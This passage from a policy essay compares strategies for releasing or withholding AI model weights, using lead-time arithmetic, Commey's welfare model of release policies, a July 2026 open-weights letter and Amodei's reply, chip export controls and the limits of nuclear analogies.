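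Advocates of the security approach want to close this gap quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including people from AI companies and chip suppliers, are planning how to reach the top level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

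A stricter policy would be not to train a model until its developer can protect it. The failed-containment reading supports this, because improving security later can't recover stolen weights. A milder policy ties precautions to what the model can do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Commey describes it, a model that crosses a defined capability threshold needs stronger security, testing and safeguards.

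Good security stops thieves, but rivals can still develop the same abilities themselves or distill the model through its public service. If a company refuses to train a model it can't protect, a less careful company may train one instead. In Kantrowitz's view, secrecy can also hide mistakes from the people best able to correct them. These are reasons not to rely on security alone, but security is unusual in that it helps to preserve every other option, since a developer can still publish weights it has kept safe.

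### A state laboratory and a criminal group

The lead-time rule helps to show whom each of these policies would delay. For AI, the rule needs another date, *p*, when some other developer publishes an equally good model. An outsider then gets access at

min(*r*, *l*, *i*, *p*)

Suppose a company has just finished a model. A foreign state laboratory could steal it in month 2 or train its own by month 8. A small criminal group could never do either. Another company is due to publish a similar model in month 5. These dates are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

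| What the companies do | State laboratory gets access | Criminal group gets access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company publishes now | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| It withholds the model, with weak security | Month 2 | Month 5 |
| It withholds the model, with perfect security | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| Weak security, but nobody else publishes before month 24 | Month 2 | Month 24 |
| Perfect security, and nobody else publishes before month 24 | Month 8 | Month 24 |

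Better security delays the state laboratory but not the criminals. An agreement among developers not to publish delays the criminals by a further nineteen months, but it does not delay a state that can already steal the weights. One developer's restraint therefore delays the criminals only until another developer publishes.

The table leaves out some complications. Criminals may be able to trick a closed model into helping them before anyone publishes an open one, although the provider can then block them. A state might share or publish a model it stole. Criminals might struggle to run a large model after downloading it, though they could rent the hardware. Even so, a policy aimed at criminals has to deal with every developer who might publish a model, while a policy aimed at states has to start with security against theft.

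### Using the time that remains

If other developers will publish anyway, a company can only affect how long the public waits. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this wait an adaptation buffer. When a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability, society learns what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare before they get a similar model.

Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two things a policy might try to control. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, which always need a great deal of computing power. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but reproducing last year's best gets much cheaper. Toner says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on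 a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep a fixed capability from everyone would have to monitor more and more people as the cost fell.

She would therefore use the buffer to train the operators of power and water systems, build defensive software using the best available models, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She offers these as examples, since she is not an expert in computer security or biology. She also supports modest delays. She thinks it is valuable that companies keep new frontier models private and that open equivalents appear only months or years later, because the delay lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts would also lengthen it by letting people start preparing sooner.

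Preparation of this kind is one form of societal adaptation, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling which systems spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They think that restrictions can provide at most a few months' delay, and that serious enforcement would require governments to license models and restrict even paid access to them. They also consider restrictions brittle, because a single discovery that makes training cheaper could leave a government exposed if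 it has relied on them and neglected other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such tools have been "superhuman" for years and are free to download, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who paid for much of the tools' development and have better access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that other transitions went badly at first. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds were able to take down major shopping sites.

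Someone who accepts all of this could still argue for publishing at once. If attackers will have the model in five months anyway, restricting it until then stops schools, hospitals and volunteer programmers from using it to find their own weaknesses in the meantime. A company that gives early access to a few dozen organisations will miss many others that need it.

The argument is strongest when defenders can act quickly. Developers can often fix a flaw in a web browser within days of its discovery, and millions of computers will install the update automatically. But hospitals may run old equipment that nobody can update without interrupting care, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. In these cases, publishing at once takes away time that defenders need. Toner's policy therefore seems better as a default, although it works only if somebody uses the delay to prepare. Kapoor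 and Narayanan doubt that the American government will, because preparation requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few companies is easier.

On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes reports of security flaws found with AI to people who can fix them. Commey notes that the White House said the clearinghouse had begun receiving and prioritising reports but did not say how many flaws anyone had fixed.

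Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is less confident that gradual adaptation would work for controlling machines more capable than humans, because society has long experience with criminals getting new tools but none with controlling such machines.

### Who would wait longest?

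Commey's paper models the argument about delay mathematically. In it, a developer has an AI model that can be used for attack or defence. The developer can keep control of access, give the model to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. Three groups want the model. Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders can look for a substitute if the developer withholds it. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait until access is easy.

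Substitutes can come from theft, distillation, a group's own research or another company's release. Commey assumes that a group which has not yet found one always has the same chance of doing so in the next month. If the group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it is still waiting after *t* years is

e^(−λt)

An immediate release would give everyone the model at once, so this formula also gives the chance that, *t* years later, a group has the model only because the developer released it. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the figures after one year are as follows.

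| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds | Still waiting after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | No substitute of their own | Nearly 100% |

If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, release helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, because fewer defenders would otherwise have found a substitute. This is the paper's central result, and it is a good reply to the assumption that withholding a model mainly delays attackers. However, opportunistic attackers gain the most. Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders if the model is much better at attack than at defence.

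To rank the policies, Commey calculates

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here *b* is the benefit from a policy at each moment, *H* is the harm, and ρ gives less weight to the distant future. *I* is a one-off penalty, mainly for the risk created by weights that nobody can recall. Harm rises as attackers' abilities outgrow defenders', and it rises faster as the gap widens. Opportunistic misuse adds to it. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove safeguards from published weights, but that the safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

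| Policy | Score with the basic assumptions | How often it was best in 2,048 variations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Publication with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages in the last column depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases when he widened the ranges and 7.7% when he narrowed them. The amount of opportunistic misuse was especially important. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

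The model is most useful for thinking about a defender-first policy. Selected defenders benefit only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish this work and τ the length of their exclusive access. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. With Commey's basic figures, defenders need about five months on average, and a year of exclusive access gives them a 70% chance. If attackers needed only four months on average, about the gap between open and closed models, the chance would fall to 45%, and a longer period would hardly improve it. Commey warns that the gap between models is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs, which nobody has measured. But the formula shows why a promise of a year's head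 start means little unless defenders work quickly.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But the most likely substitute is a model that another company publishes, which both groups can download on the same day. If most people get access this way, withholding a model delays attackers and defenders by about the same amount. Attackers then have an advantage only through routes such as theft, which honest defenders can't use. Commey acknowledges excluding such shared events, which probably weaken the case for release that rests on defenders having to wait longer.

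The model also treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed. A real release might lead competitors to publish sooner, or make them see less value in publishing at all. Every number in the model is an assumption, as Commey says repeatedly, and he always assumes that publication has larger everyday benefits than controlled access. His paper therefore can't show which policy is best, but it does identify what a developer would need to measure before claiming that a restriction gains time, starting with how long each group would wait without the restriction.

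### The letter of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 brought these disagreements into American politics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation. Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear on 23 July, without saying so directly, that he did not support a ban.

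The next day Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, shared Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open models make AI cheaper, let customers control their own data and prevent a few companies from keeping most of the gains. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

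On security, the signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. But they say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that a large community can find and fix weaknesses better than a few companies can. They add that closed models may be breached too.

The signatories use all three readings in the letter. They present openness as a choice that America should make, which is the deliberate-release reading. Their argument about defenders depends on inevitability, since it assumes that attackers will have good models regardless, and so does their warning that restrictions would drive innovation overseas. When they say that closed models can be breached, they rely on failed containment. These readings don't contradict each other here, but each appears only where it supports openness. The signatories don't estimate how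 long a criminal group would have to wait for a good model if nobody published one, although their security argument depends heavily on the answer.

Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can profit no matter who develops the models. OpenAI and Google signed but still sell closed models, and signing did not oblige them to publish any. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier company that refused to sign, which left it alone in defending the sale of closed models, a business OpenAI and Google also still depend on.

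Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. The lead-time rule supports this argument, since such a ban would not change when any attacker gets a model.

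His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is misuse, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he thinks open weights may increase this risk.

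Amodei proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The measures on chips and distillation rest on the failed-containment reading, because they are meant to close routes by which China gets abilities that American companies wanted to keep. Mandatory testing is based on the view that release is a choice, and that someone should examine a model before its developer releases it. Amodei therefore rejects inevitability, at least for the frontier. His proposals would also protect Anthropic's business from Chinese competition, though he says this has never been his goal.

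Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. They disagree mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while even a very fast vaccine programme takes years to protect everyone. He says testing should settle such questions. Tests could measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast a country would distribute a vaccine. A government would have to judge that separately, and the signatories could still argue that wider access speeds up the defence.

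Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and so would require China's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China also has reason to fear them. American and Chinese experts have explored the same idea in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Without such an agreement, mandatory testing in America could delay American releases while criminals downloaded an untested model from elsewhere. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026) makes the related objection that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in America and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

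### Could restrictions make things worse?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can move risky activity to places where nobody monitors it. A country without large data centres can either run an open model on its own computers or send its data to a foreign provider. If open models become unavailable, people may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation. Gomes mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

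The smuggling shows that people evade controls, but not that those people would have been easier to supervise without controls. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These were public tools that employers had banned, so the survey is only weak evidence of what would happen if a government restricted open weights.

Gomes would build the controls into hardware. Chips would produce signed records of large training runs and report regularly to a licensing authority, and a chip that failed to report would lose some of its abilities. The most powerful models would run only in registered copies. This would allow better supervision than a ban on downloads, but it would give up much of the openness that Gomes wants to protect, because a model that runs only in registered copies is not open-weight in the usual sense.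 Old chips would also remain in use for years, and Gomes himself stresses that people can already run and modify smaller models on ordinary computers.

### What chip controls can and can't do

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, so a government can restrict them more easily than it can restrict a file. Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States without American ones. Toner also sees more promise in chip controls when the goal is to restrict frontier AI. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips, a purchase that is hard to hide, but export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement.

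Controls on chips also can't undo training that has already happened. A Chinese company that has trained a model can publish it, and Commey notes that people abroad can then use it whatever America does about later hardware shipments. The hardware needed to run a model like Kimi K3 is still a real obstacle for small groups, but this obstacle tends to shrink. According to figures Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

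Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling until anyone with enough land could extract it from the soil. Inspectors would have to watch almost everybody and would catch fewer and fewer offenders. Uranium controls have lasted partly because this never happened. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving a lead in training new models than at keeping any particular ability scarce.

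American policy in 2026 did not pursue even this narrower aim consistently. In January the government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to some Chinese customers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. In May it kept its worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Its 2025 AI Action Plan also supported open-weight models at home.

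### Where the analogies break down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that governments controlled from the start, while private companies lead in AI and sell it for countless purposes. Hatz replies that, despite such differences, researchers can use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, warn about policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence, but her review can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because she included only works that used it to make recommendations.

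For decisions about release, the analogy fails most clearly when applied to model weights. Hatz notes that publishing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Training a model takes tacit knowledge, as did early printing and, as MacKenzie and Spinardi described, designing nuclear weapons. But the weights contain much of what that knowledge produced, so a person who downloads them doesn't need to know how the developer chose its data or fixed a failed training run. Publishing weights therefore removes a barrier that slowed the spread of both printing and the bomb.

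Tacit knowledge can still protect people at a later stage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even with a model's advice, someone making a biological weapon must obtain materials, use specialised equipment and do difficult laboratory work. In an attack on a computer network, the model may be able to do much of the practical work itself. The historical lesson about skill is therefore more reassuring for biology than for hacking, though it becomes less reassuring as models get better at teaching laboratory work.

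The comparison with open-source software that the July letter's signatories rely on has a different weakness. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, other users want the repair because the flaw endangers them. A criminal who uses a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version. Outsiders can find and report problems in open weights, and honest users will benefit, but the repairs won't reach the copies most likely to be misused.

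Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the American controls on encryption, which the government eventually relaxed to almost everyone's benefit. But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model that finds software flaws helps its user attack as well as defend. Their example of free tools for finding flaws is closer to the present case, and it gives some reason to expect defenders to do well in the long run, provided they have as much skill and money as they had then.

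Nuclear history may be most useful as a warning about the politics of control. Hatz cites an analysis of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. Chip controls, which are openly meant to preserve an American lead, may slow Chinese developers, but they could also make it harder to get China to join the global testing that Amodei wants.
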